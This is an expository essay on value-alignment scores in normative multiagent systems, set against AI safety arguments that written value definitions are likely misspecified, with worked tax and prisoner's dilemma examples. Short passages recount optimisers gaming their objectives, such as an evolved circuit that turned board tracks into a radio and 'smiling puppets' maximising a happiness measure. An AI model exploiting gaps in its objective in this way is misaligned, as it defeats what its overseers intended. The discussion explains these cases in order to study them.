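# Value-alignment scores when the values themselves may be wrong

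## Two accounts of the value alignment problem

The value alignment problem is how to make artificial systems behave in accordance with human values. Two research communities use the term, but they start from opposite assumptions about how well we know those values. Researchers on normative multiagent systems, in which explicit rules govern the behaviour of interacting people and software, take a list of values as given and look for rules that promote them. Many AI safety researchers expect any written statement of human values to contain errors, and try to design machines that behave tolerably despite them.

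Work on normative systems uses an alignment score, usually between -1 and 1, to measure how far a set of rules promotes a value. The score is based on a written definition of the value, so its usefulness depends on how well that definition captures the value.

### Norms, states and values in a tax scheme

Income tax is an everyday example. The agents are the earners, their employers and perhaps some payroll software. A state is a description of the world at one moment, which here can be just a list of how much money each person holds. Paying a salary is an action, which moves the world from one state to the next. A norm is a rule that permits, forbids, requires, taxes or penalises actions, and so changes which states the system reaches. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same example. Without a tax, paying a salary adds the whole amount to the money a person already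 holds. Under a 20 per cent income tax, the same action adds only four fifths of the salary and so leads to a different state.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, distinguish norms from values. An earner either complies with a tax rule or violates it, whereas conduct promotes or undermines a value, such as equality, by degrees. Sileno and Zurek model norms as constraints that define a region of acceptable conduct, and values as objectives to pursue within it. The region may exclude conduct of high value, and the norms in force may fail to promote the values they exist to promote, so somebody has to keep assessing the norms. An alignment score is one tool for doing this.

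Whether the 20 per cent tax promotes equality depends on what "equality" means. Suppose that one person earns 1,000 and another 3,000, that both start with nothing, and that we ignore how the treasury uses the money. The tax leaves them with 800 and 2,400. The gap shrinks from 2,000 to 1,600, so if equality means a small gap, the tax promotes it. But the richer person still has three times as much as the poorer one, so if equality means a low ratio, the tax has no effect on it. If equality means that women and men receive the same pay for the same work, neither the gap nor the ratio is relevant.

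The word "equality" on its own is a value label. A function that grades states, whether by the gap or the ratio, is a value definition. The intended value is what the taxpayers mean by the word, or would endorse. Misspecification is a mismatch between the definition and the intended value.

### A society chooses its values and designs norms

Sierra and colleagues build on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They assume that each society adopts a finite set of values, orders them by importance and designs norms that encourage behaviour in line with them. Individuals also adopt and order values, which may differ from society's. In the model, values are used to rank states, and therefore the actions that lead to them. The designer then looks for norms under which the system tends to move towards higher-ranked states. To measure this, Sierra and colleagues write each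 value as a fixed preference function over pairs of states and average it over the paths that the norms make possible.

They also openly make strong assumptions about the world. The system is an online space where people and software interact under regulation. It has a fixed ontology, meaning a fixed list of the kinds of thing it contains. At any moment it has one explicit state, the same for every agent, which changes only through admissible events and actions that comply with the rules. An auction site's software comes close to this, because it blocks illegal bids and bidders can't get around it. A national income tax fits less well, because people hide income and move abroad. *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of setting, a governed community of people and artificial agents.

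Sierra and colleagues allow for disagreement about values. They attach every preference function to a particular agent and remark that equality may mean different things to different people. Their worked example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, with taxes on the winnings. They write four rival functions, all labelled equality, that range from strict concern for equal winnings to personal gain regardless of equality, and the best tax can depend on which function is used. But the model does not represent doubt about any one of the functions. Once an agent's function is written down, the calculation treats it as that agent's value. They leave the question of how social values arise from individual ones for later work.

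### An objective that is probably wrong

The opposite starting point is older than either research community. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reviewed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thirteen years after his book on it. By then, checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them after the programs had practiced for ten to twenty hours. He took this as proof that a machine can escape its maker's effective control. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which carries out requests literally, and gave the example of a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a large stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

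Wiener drew a warning from this: people should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. The warning is often quoted without its condition. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is one example. Wiener was writing about machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once we have started them, because they act too fast and too irrevocably for us to gather the information in time. Some decisions can be reversed, as when a parliament repeals a bad tax, but the bottle factory shows that this is not always enough. Everything there except the bankruptcy was reversible, but the owner learned of the problem too late.

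*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest argument for why the purpose put into a machine might be wrong. An instruction to cure cancer, given to a very capable machine, does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Greater intelligence would not by itself solve this problem, because a machine could work out what its builders meant without being built to act on it. Similarly, people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and still use contraceptives.

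The argument is mainly about what an objective leaves out. Soares considers Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to have a machine maximise the positive human emotions that a trained recogniser detects. Possible outcomes vary in the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in a small region of these possibilities, where such objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. Hibbard's objective depends only on the number, which is highest when the objects are tiny, take few resources to make and have no moral worth, so a vast number of smiling puppets would satisfy it best. Hibbard later accepted that the proposal had this flaw.

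An optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values, a general point that Soares takes from a 2014 comment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Forbidding the puppets does not help much, because the search moves to the nearest path that nobody has forbidden. The programmer also cannot count on having imagined the relevant paths. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

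The tax scheme can have the same problem. If equality is defined as a small gap in after-tax income and a program searches all possible rates, the best-scoring rate is 100 per cent, because it leaves everyone with nothing. A person comparing three hand-written taxes would reject that one immediately, but designers can rely less on noticing such flaws as the search becomes longer and more automatic.

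Soares concludes that specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible". He assumes, without defending it there, that human values are complex and fragile, so that failure along one dimension can destroy most of what is worth having. He proposes that the system learn values from labelled examples instead. People can train a system this way to recognise cats in videos, even though nobody can write down a rule for it, and perhaps they can do the same for good and bad outcomes. He acknowledges that this moves some of the difficulty into the examples, since a programmer who forgot a dimension when writing the objective may forget it again when collecting the data.

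Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, turns the doubt about objectives into a design rule. AI, he writes, has studied how machines achieve objectives and has simply assumed that somebody supplies the right ones. He proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's purpose is to maximise the realisation of human values, and it has no purpose of its own.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those values are.
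3. It can learn about them by observing the choices that people make.

A later version, in Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, refers to preferences instead of values and treats human behaviour as the "ultimate source" of information about them. Here, "uncertain" is a technical term meaning that the machine holds a probability distribution over possible human objectives and updates it based on what people do.

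Russell points out that uncertainty about the objective would make no difference if no further evidence could ever arrive, because the best policy would be the same as for a single definite objective, the average of the candidates. Uncertainty matters when people's conduct carries information about the objective. The machine then has reason to ask questions and to leave its off-switch working, because a person who reaches for the switch gives it such information. Russell and his colleagues develop this idea in a family of models called assistance games. He acknowledges that conduct is imperfect evidence, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and a chess player who wants to win can still play losing moves.

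### What the normative-systems researchers took from Russell

The two communities are connected. Sierra and colleagues sort existing work on value alignment into guidelines and certification, design methods that treat values as requirements, and attempts to make autonomous entities provably comply with values. They cite Russell's essay for the third category and place their own model there. Osman, a co-author, still opens *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (2025) with the same call for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values".

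Sierra and colleagues adopt Russell's aim of proving results but leave out his uncertainty principle. Their model has no distribution over candidate definitions of equality, and no step that revises the definition in response to people's behaviour, so a calculation in their style establishes that a norm promotes equality as defined. Russell reports that, in some cases, a person can be proved to do better in expectation with the machine than without it, whatever that person's true objective is. Both kinds of theorem are worth having, but only Russell's still holds if the definition turns out to be wrong.

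The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but they differ on how often people can specify their objectives completely and correctly. Russell accepts that if people could do this, the traditional approach would be a special case of his own. He thinks this is very unlikely outside laboratories and artificial settings such as a chessboard.

The two accounts are also closer than they were. Osman now complains that the AI literature usually specifies values only by label, and notes that economists have produced many formulas for income inequality alone, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Osman wants systems to learn what a value means to the people concerned. In a hospital project that the paper describes, an algorithm is meant to search for the formulas that best fit doctors' judgements. This is value learning, but it is still some way from Russell's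 second principle, because the outline has no step for including the remaining doubt about the best-fitting formula in the assessment of alignment.

### Four senses of "unknown"

When people say that human values are unknown, they may have any of four situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

The value may be known to people but unknown to the machine, which is the basic case in Russell's framework. The taxpayers agree that they mean the ratio and could say so, but nobody has put that definition into the software. A designer of norms solves this problem completely by writing the definition into the system.

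The value may also be known but hard to state. People can tell a fair tax from an unfair one, yet cannot write down a function that separates the two. Russell adds in a footnote that the humans in his account "know" their objective only in the sense of acting as if they did, much as English speakers know the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes this difficulty in its description of alignment as building models that represent and safely optimise "hard-to-specify human values". Value learning is a response to this difficulty. A designer who must write a definition anyway will write a poor one, and the resulting score will look as exact as one based on a good definition.

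People may dispute what the value means. One party may mean the gap and another the ratio, even if each can state its view precisely. A machine that had learned both views perfectly would still need a rule for combining them. The normative-systems model is somewhat better equipped for this, at least in its notation. Sierra and colleagues define functions that aggregate preferences across people and across values. They offer the plain average as an example and warn that with other functions the result can depend on the order of aggregation, but they do not say which function a society should use. Russell lists the case of several people with different interests as an open problem. The choice of function also raises the question of who may legitimately choose the values when not everyone can take part. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) call this the challenge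 of authority selection.

Finally, there may be no fact that settles what the value is. A taxpayer may have no view on whether equality should take account of unpaid care work until someone asks, and the answer may then depend on how the question is put. Soares comes nearest to this when he discusses operators who do not know what they intend, and who can only ask for what they would want with more knowledge and time to think. A machine might try to work this out by searching for the moral arguments that would bring its operator to a stable view. But a powerful search for persuasive arguments may find ones that are invalid but irresistible, and once the operator has heard such an argument, his judgment of its validity is unreliable. Soares also writes as though there were usually an answer to find. If there is none, there is no true objective to assign probabilities to, and Russell's second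 principle no longer applies. A written definition can at least settle the matter by decision, as a statute does when it fixes a poverty line. People can then object to the decision, but not on the ground that it misreports what they already meant.

Großmann divides the subject differently, into a normative problem of deciding what the target should be, an epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what effects actions will have, and a dynamic problem that arises when the target changes. The epistemic problem includes both values the machine does not know and ordinary factual ignorance, such as not knowing how many people will work less under a higher tax. Disputed values fall under the normative problem, and this seems to include unsettled values, which he does not separate from them. Values that are hard to state do not fit neatly under either problem, because he treats translating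 them into a usable objective as a further difficulty that remains after somebody has chosen the target.

The dynamic problem adds something new, because a value in any of the four situations can also change. Großmann stresses that the system itself may change it. For example, a generation that grows up under a flat tax may come to think that equality means equal rates.

His paper mostly argues against expecting much from alignment, but it also gives a reason to write definitions down. If nobody fixes the intention in advance, almost any bad result can later be called "unintended", and a claim of misalignment can't be tested. Even a doubtful definition can be shown to be wrong once it is written down, which is usually impossible with an unwritten intention.

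### The institution and the general-purpose agent

Much of the disagreement arises because the two communities have different settings in mind. Van Lier and colleagues write about robots capable of open-ended learning, whose designers cannot know what the robots will learn, what people will use them for, or how their arrival will change the places they work in. They distinguish these unknowns from ordinary uncertainties, for which a designer has evidence. A fixed value definition in such a robot will eventually be used to score states that its author never considered, and that differ along dimensions the definition omits. If the robot also acts quickly, Wiener's condition holds in full. Starting from doubt is sensible in this setting. Van Lier and colleagues go further, arguing that misalignment will keep occurring whatever anyone does and that designers should work out when it is acceptable.

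A tax office or an online marketplace has a limited purpose and records a limited set of facts. Someone is accountable for its rules and can change them. Its members need to know the rules in advance, and a tax rate that changed with the treasury's latest estimate of human values would be a bad one for that reason alone. So it is reasonable to start with a written list of values and look for definite norms. But this does not require certainty about how the values are defined. Taxpayers need a definite rate, while the official who judges whether it promotes equality can consider several definitions of equality. Accountability also works only when errors are discovered, and a score computed from a mistaken definition will not reveal the mistake.

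## Writing a value down and scoring norms against it

To get an alignment score, a designer has to describe a society, write a definition of the value and calculate what happens under the norms. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, give the fullest account of how to do this. They have in mind a platform whose host did not build the agents that use it and cannot change how they reason, so they look for good rules instead. The procedure has six steps:

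1. Describe the states, by choosing variables that fully specify the system at any moment.
2. Define the norms. Each has parameters, such as a tax rate, and a range that the parameters must stay within.
3. Write the value definition, a function that grades every state from -1 (strongly opposes the value) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongly promotes it).
4. Simulate the society under the norms, and record the path, which is the sequence of states it passes through.
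5. Average the grades over many simulated paths.
6. Search the parameter ranges for the norms with the highest average.

### Four people and a tax

Suppose a society has four members, who hold 10, 20, 30 and 40, and its state is just this list. Under the norm, everyone pays 20 per cent of what they hold, and the treasury shares the proceeds equally among them. The tax rate is the norm's only parameter.

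To define equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a common measure of inequality in income or wealth. For $n$ people with wealth $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average wealth $\bar{x}$, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The numerator adds up the gaps between all pairs of people and counts each pair twice. Because the denominator contains the average, doubling everyone's wealth leaves the index unchanged. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount, and close to 1 when one member of a large society holds everything.

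Here the six gaps are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30. They add up to 100, or 200 with each pair counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, so $G$ = 0.25. The value definition is $1-2G$, which turns an index between 0 and 1 into a grade between 1 and -1. The starting state therefore gets a grade of 0.5.

The tax takes 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each person gets back 5, so they end up with 13, 21, 29 and 37. The gaps between them shrink by a fifth and the average stays at 25, so $G$ falls to 0.20 and the grade rises to 0.6.

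Now suppose the richest person evades the tax half the time, so there are two equally likely paths instead of one. When she evades it, the others pay 12 between them, everyone receives 3, and the four end up with 11, 19, 27 and 43. $G$ is then 0.26 and the grade is 0.48, slightly worse than with no tax, because the evader receives a share of a fund she has not paid into. The tax's alignment score is the average of the two paths' grades, 0.54.

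The last step is to search for the tax rate with the highest grade. If everyone pays, a tax rate of $t$ gives a grade of $0.5+0.5t$, so the best rate is 100 per cent. That was also the best rate when equality meant a small gap in after-tax income, but here everyone ends up with 25 instead of nothing.

In a larger model, no simple formula gives the score for each set of parameters, so Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 100 candidate sets of norms, combines high-scoring ones to produce new candidates, and carries over the best few unchanged. It stops when a candidate scores above 0.9, or when the search has stalled or run for too long. The method requires only the scores, so it suits scores that come from a simulation. It returns the best norms it has found, which may not be the best possible.

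### Two formulas for the score

Sierra and colleagues grade the changes along a path, whereas Montes and Sierra grade the state at its end. The average-change score of Sierra and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\mathrm{length}(p)}\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s_{d-1},s_{d})}{\sum_{p}\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

Here $n$ is the norm, $v$ is the value, and $\alpha$ is the agent whose understanding of the value the score uses. The sum over $p$ covers every path possible under the norm, and the sum over $d$ covers the transitions along that path, so $s_{d-1}$ and $s_d$ are the states just before and just after transition $d$. $\mathrm{Prf}$ is the value definition, which gives a number between -1 and 1 for how much $\alpha$ prefers the later state to the earlier one with respect to $v$. The denominator is the total number of transitions, so the score is the average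 preference per transition.

This average gives every transition on every path the same weight, as though all were equally likely. Sierra and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, because norms make some states easier to reach than others and people do not act at random. They suggest using the real probabilities when they are known, and perhaps giving more weight to states in the distant future.

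The final-state score of Montes and Sierra is

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}=\mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\mathrm{out}(P_N))\right]$$

$N$ is a set of norms with all its parameters set, $P_N$ is a random path under those norms, and $\mathrm{out}(P_N)$ is the last state on that path. The function $f_v$ is the value definition, which now maps a single state to a score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The 0.54 for the tax with an evader is a score of this kind.

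Even a small society usually has far too many paths to list, so both teams use Monte Carlo sampling. They run the simulation many times with random draws and average the results. For $x$ sampled paths of $l$ transitions each, the average-change score is the sum of the preferences divided by $x \times l$, and the final-state score is the sum of the $x$ final grades divided by $x$. Montes and Sierra use 500 paths of ten transitions in their simulated tax society, and Sierra and colleagues use 20,000 paths of ten games in their prisoner's dilemma.

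Since grades lie between -1 and 1, the standard error of an average is at most about 0.045 over 500 paths and 0.007 over 20,000. A search tends to pick candidates whose sampled paths happened to score well, so it is sensible to score the winner again on fresh paths. Using more paths reduces sampling error, but not errors in the definition of the value.

The two formulas can give very different numbers for the same tax, and a longer horizon can raise one score while lowering the other. Suppose everyone pays and the preference between two states is half the difference between their grades, which keeps it between -1 and 1. One round of the tax raises the grade from 0.5 to 0.6, so the final-state score is 0.6 and the average-change score is 0.05. If the society repeats the tax for ten rounds, the gaps shrink by a fifth each time, $G$ falls to about 0.027, and the final-state score rises to 0.95.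 The grade rises by about 0.45 in total, and half of that divided by ten transitions gives an average-change score of about 0.02.

With the preference defined this way, both formulas still rank any two taxes in the same order if the starting state and the number of rounds are the same. But Sierra and colleagues also allow preferences that do not come from differences between grades, and the two rankings can then differ.

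Zero also means something different in each formula. The society's final-state score is 0.6 with the tax, but it would have been 0.5 without it. The tax contributed the difference of 0.1, which both teams call relative alignment. An average-change score measures movement regardless of where the society started, so norms that keep it in an excellent state and norms that keep it in a terrible one both score 0.

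In an example from *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), a rule that makes a self-driving car always drive slowly keeps it in the "safe" state and scores 0 for safety, the same as a rule with no bearing on safety. A rule that lets the car drive fast scores about -0.22. *Measuring Value Alignment* uses a variant of Sierra and colleagues' average-change formula that averages within each path first and then across paths, so a short path counts as much as a long one. If one path has a single transition with a preference of 0.6, and another has three transitions each with a preference of 0, Sierra and colleagues' formula gives 0.15 and the variant gives 0.3. The paper lists as a limitation that its formula doesn't account for uncertainty about the preferences themselves.

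### Scoring norms without a simulation

Both formulas depend on a model of how the society behaves, but the method in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) does not. It takes as input a norm promotion function, which rates each norm between -1 and 1 for each value. In the paper's example of border control at an airport, a norm that lets all passengers cross freely has a rate of 1 for free movement and -1 for safety. Norms that make passengers register a passport or fill in a form have the opposite rates. The method converts the society's ranking of the values into weights and calculates each norm's total as the weighted sum of its rates. A solver then looks for the set of norms with the highest combined total in which no norms conflict with or duplicate each other. It can also take the cost of the norms into account.

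In the airport example, society prefers free movement to safety. The formula therefore gives free crossing a positive total and each form requirement a negative total of the same size, so the best choice is free crossing alone. But Serramia and colleagues report that the best sets combine free crossing with a form requirement for either locals or visitors, which is correct only if one ignores the negative rates.

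Montes and Sierra object that this approach puts the rates in "without further justification". They argue that people should judge a norm's support for a value by the norm's outcomes. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) justifies the rates differently, by deriving them from judgements about actions. For each action and each value, the method needs two numbers between -1 and 1, one for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and one for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. The two numbers cannot both be positive or both be negative. An obligation promotes the value by half the difference between them, and a prohibition by the same amount with the sign reversed. For a permission, the decision-maker chooses what fraction of the obligation's amount to use.

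In their example, agents walking down a street come across rubbish. For civility, clearing rubbish out of one's way rates 0.8 and not clearing it rates 0. For timeliness, the ratings are -0.5 and 0.5. An obligation to clear rubbish out of one's way therefore promotes civility by 0.4 and timeliness by -0.5. Civility ranks higher and gets a weight of 2, against 1 for timeliness, so the total is 2 × 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clear all the rubbish in sight totals 0, and permission to kick rubbish aside totals -1. The solver chooses the first obligation.

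The weight of 2 is only a convention. The ranking shows that civility matters more, but not how much more, and Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal way to turn ranks into weights. A weight of 1.2 is consistent with the same ranking, but it would give all three norms negative totals, and the solver would choose none of them.

The judgements can also come from the public. In a second example, Serramia and colleagues take them from the European Values Study, a large survey run every nine years. Most respondents in both Sweden and the Czech Republic said that religion was not important in their lives, and the researchers read this as ranking permissiveness above religion. Yet a norm permitting homosexual couples to adopt scores 0.56 for Sweden and only 0.07 for the Czech Republic, because respondents in the two countries judge the action differently. These scores also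 depend on several choices the researchers made. They used answers about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples as judgements of adoption, and they assumed that a person's rating for skipping an action is the negative of the rating for performing it.

Whether to simulate or to collect judgements depends partly on the value. A tax's effect on inequality depends on who evades it and where the money goes. People may well agree that paying tax is praiseworthy, but their agreement would not reveal that the tax on the four people backfires when the richest never pays. Other values concern conduct more than results, and Sileno and Zurek point out that values may attach to procedures themselves. The 2018 paper gives the example of wearing dark clothes to a funeral, which promotes respect. A designer who wanted to capture this in a simulation would have to include everyone's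 clothes in the description of the state.

### What the designer supplies

The score of 0.6 for the tax on four people depends on at least eight choices. The right-hand column of the table changes one of them at a time.

| Input | Choice in the example | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value label | Equality | If the value is prosperity, defined as total wealth, the tax has no effect, because the total stays at 100. |
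| State features | Each person's wealth | If the poorest and richest live together, and so do the middle two, each household holds 50 both before and after the tax. |
| Norms and their ranges | A flat tax at any rate, with equal shares | If rates above 10 per cent are out of bounds, the search never considers this tax. |
| Behaviour | Everyone pays | If the richest person always evades, the score is 0.48. |
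| Function | Gini index | If equality means that nobody holds less than 15, the tax has no effect, because one person is still below that line. |
| Scale | $1-2G$ | With $1-\frac{8}{3}G$, the score is 0.47. |
| Horizon | One round | After ten rounds, the score is 0.95. |
| Weights | Equality is the only value | In a plain average with a second value that has a grade of -0.4, the score is 0.1. |

The theory gives little guidance on most of these choices. Montes and Sierra describe the state features as proxies for the value. Sierra and colleagues say that preferences must depend on the relevant properties of states, but leave the function that connects the two for future work. They note in a footnote that one system may have several sets of observable variables for the same value, and several ways of scoring them.

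The scale affects both the score and the choice of norms. In a society of four, the Gini index is at most 0.75, when one person holds everything, so $1-2G$ never falls below -0.5. A designer who wants the worst case to score -1 would use the alternative in the table. The scale also determines which state counts as neutral. With $1-2G$, the neutral state is a Gini index of 0.5, and Montes and Sierra's only reason for this is that it lies halfway between the extremes.

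Because the score is an average of grades, the scale also determines how the method treats risk. Suppose that one tax is certain to produce a Gini index of 0.25, while another produces 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. Under $1-2G$, both score 0.5. The function $1-2G^2$ ranks all states in the same order, but the certain outcome scores higher, at 0.875 to 0.83. Under $1-2\sqrt{G}$, which also preserves the order, the gamble scores higher, at 0.05 to 0. So knowing exactly which distributions people consider more equal isn't enough to determine which tax will score best.

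Some definitions have no fixed range. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets a value definition assign any real number to the things it grades, so the efficiency of a journey could be its negative travel time. Minutes are easy to interpret but hard to compare with a grade for another value. Montes and Sierra chose a bounded range to make such comparisons easier. Even with a common range, somebody still has to decide whether a rise of 0.1 in equality matters as much as a rise of 0.1 in fairness. Sileno and Zurek note that people can also assess values without a numerical scale, by ranking some alternatives above others and leaving the rest unranked. This avoids false precision, but such a ranking cannot be used in either averaging formula.

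With several values, the designer also has to decide whether success on one can make up for failure on another. A plain average allows this, so grades of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5. Montes and Sierra want norms to score well on both equality and fairness at once, so they multiply the two grades, which here gives 0.09. They need a special rule for two negative grades, whose product would otherwise be positive.

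### Who should control the definition

Montes and Sierra want the designer to make these decisions. Following Schwartz's theory, they distinguish between an abstract value, its goal in a particular context, and its ultimate purpose, such as helping a group to survive or cooperate. The goal of equality, for instance, may be to redistribute wealth in tax policy and to share the chores in a household. Montes and Sierra base their definitions on goals because these are concrete enough for people to check whether a system has met them, while concerns about survival do not really apply to software agents. Using goals also gives the designer "complete control on the meaning of values". The designer decides in advance what equality requires in each context, so the agents do not learn it themselves.

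Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, make a broader case for explicit definitions. They propose translating each value into requirements on a system's inputs and outputs and monitoring these, so that an auditor can check the system without seeing inside it. In their example, a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages might define fairness partly as granting a mortgage whenever the monthly payments are below 30 per cent of the customer's expected income. It might also require the same decision on similar loans for customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than 100 dollars.

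Aler Tubella and colleagues care that the bank has written these norms down and linked each to a particular view of fairness. Customers can then see what the bank means by "fairness" and decide how far to trust it, and there is a basis for holding someone accountable. They do not claim that the bank's norms are the best ones. They also want designers to document how they chose the values and who took part.

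Explicit definitions make some mistakes easier to find. To decide which customers are in similar situations, the bank could compare their expected income over the next year or over the next ten. The longer period favours people with permanent jobs, since temporary staff cannot guarantee an income so far ahead. Anyone who reads the definition can notice this and object. The same bias would be harder to spot in a neural network trained on the bank's past decisions.

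These are good reasons to write a definition down and name the person responsible for it, but the definition may still be wrong. The designer fully controls the function in the program, but not what taxpayers mean by "equality". *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) assumes that people already have their own alignment function for each value, which is "difficult to elicit or unknown". If so, the designer's function is an estimate of theirs and may be a poor one. If people have no settled meaning in mind, a software team usually lacks the authority a legislature has to choose one for them.

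A written definition can also give a mistake more influence. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes placing an AI system's normative choices in an explicit probabilistic layer that people can inspect and correct. It also warns that failures in governing this layer spread unnoticed through the rest of the system. Such failures are more serious because the layer's orderly records may carry more authority within an institution than a language model's bare output. An alignment score of 0.95 could carry similar authority.

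Aler Tubella and colleagues describe checking the requirements as an approximation to checking the value. Sileno and Zurek warn that a formal rule may be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date. An auditor could confirm every step behind the 0.6 without asking any of the four people what they mean by equality.

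## Testing whether the written definition is the value people meant

An arithmetic test written in difficult English is partly a test of reading, so a low mark does not show that a pupil is bad at arithmetic, even if the marking is faultless. The test lacks construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it names. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, applies the idea to AI. A high score on a benchmark for "intelligence" may be irrelevant or even misleading if the tasks have little to do with intelligence.

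For an alignment score, the concept is the intended value and the measure is the value definition. Nobody can compare the two directly, because a designer who had the intended value in a usable form would have made it the definition. But a designer can look for signs of a mismatch by swapping in a rival definition to see whether the norms' ranking changes, by looking closely at the society that the best-scoring norms produce, and by searching for cases in which readers of the same text disagree about what it requires.

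### Swapping in a rival definition

The prisoner's dilemma example from Sierra and colleagues shows how much a swap can change. If both players, A and B, cooperate, each wins 6. If both defect, meaning they refuse to cooperate, each wins 3. If only one defects, the defector wins 9 and the other gets nothing. A state consists of the two players' running totals.

Sierra and colleagues compare three norms: no tax, an incremental tax and a flat tax. The incremental tax takes nothing from winnings of 3, takes 3 from winnings of 6, and takes 5 from winnings of 9, so players keep 3, 3 and 4. The flat tax takes a third of all winnings, so they keep 2, 4 and 6.

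All four definitions of equality describe A's preferences. In the table below, $x$ and $y$ are A's and B's totals before a round, and $x'$ and $y'$ are their totals after it. The last three columns give the scores for one round in which both players start with 10, A cooperates, and B is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| What A prefers | Formula | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
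| More equal totals | $\frac{\lvert x-y\rvert}{\max(x,y)}-\frac{\lvert x'-y'\rvert}{\max(x',y')}$ | -0.237 | -0.143 | -0.188 |
| More equal totals, but only if A does not lose | $\left(1-\frac{\lvert y'-x'\rvert}{\max(x',y')}\right)\frac{x'-x}{x'}$ | 0.188 | 0.115 | 0.143 |
| More for A, but only if equality does not fall | $\frac{x'-x}{2x'}-\frac{y'-y}{2y'}$ | -0.118 | -0.071 | -0.094 |
| More for A | $\frac{x'-x}{x'}$ | 0.188 | 0.115 | 0.143 |

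In the top row, the round without a tax ends at (16, 16) if B cooperates and (10, 19) if B defects. The totals started equal, so the first outcome gets a preference of 0 and the second gets -9/19, or about -0.474, for an average of -0.237. With the incremental tax, the round ends at (13, 13) or (10, 14), and the average is half of -4/14, or about -0.143. With the flat tax, it ends at (14, 14) or (10, 16), and the average is about -0.188. The incremental tax is best and no tax is worst.

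In the bottom row, only A's winnings count. If B defects, A wins nothing under any norm. If B cooperates, A's total rises from 10 to 16 without a tax, to 13 with the incremental tax and to 14 with the flat tax. Half of 6/16, 3/13 and 4/14 gives scores of 0.188, 0.115 and 0.143. Having no tax now scores best and the incremental tax scores worst, so the ranking has reversed.

Sierra and colleagues found nearly the same reversal when they simulated ten games at a time, with A always cooperating and B choosing at random. With the top definition, the incremental tax came first, and the flat tax and no tax tied. With the bottom definition, no tax came first, followed by the flat tax and then the incremental tax. The tie makes sense because a flat tax takes the same share from both players, so it has little effect on the ratio between their winnings. A flat tax matters more in the single round above,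 where each player also has an untaxed 10.

This reversal is weak evidence against the top definition, though, because hardly anyone who says "equality" means "more for me". A swap is informative only if the rival definition is a plausible account of what people meant. The two definitions in the middle of the table look more plausible, but in this round the one that is supposed to put equality first gives the same scores as pure self-interest, and the one that is supposed to put A's gain first gives exactly half the scores of strict equality.

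One more case shows that neither formula matches its description. Suppose there is no tax, both players have 10, A defects and B cooperates. The totals are now 19 and 10, so equality has fallen. The third definition should not reward A's gain in that case, yet its formula gives 9/38, or 0.237. The second definition gives 0.249. It can never give a negative number, because totals never go down in this game, so it can't show that a change has made things less equal. A designer can catch such mistakes by working through a few cases by hand before running any simulation.

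A swap can also miss a difference between definitions. When both players choose at random between cooperating and defecting, Sierra and colleagues find that the three norms tie under all four definitions. A designer who tried only that behaviour might conclude that the choice of definition didn't matter.

### When standard inequality indices disagree

Economists' many formulas for inequality make better rivals. The World Bank textbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives two lists of six incomes, in thousands of dollars, with the same average:

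- 4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 16
- 3.4, 6.1, 6, 6.5, 14, 16

The Gini index is 0.282 for the first list and 0.280 for the second, so the second is slightly more equal by this measure. The Atkinson index, in the version used here, is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. It is 0.127 for the first list and 0.132 for the second, so the first is more equal by this measure. If a tax reform turned the first list into the second, a designer who used the Gini index would report that the reform promoted equality, and one who used the Atkinson index would report that it reduced it.

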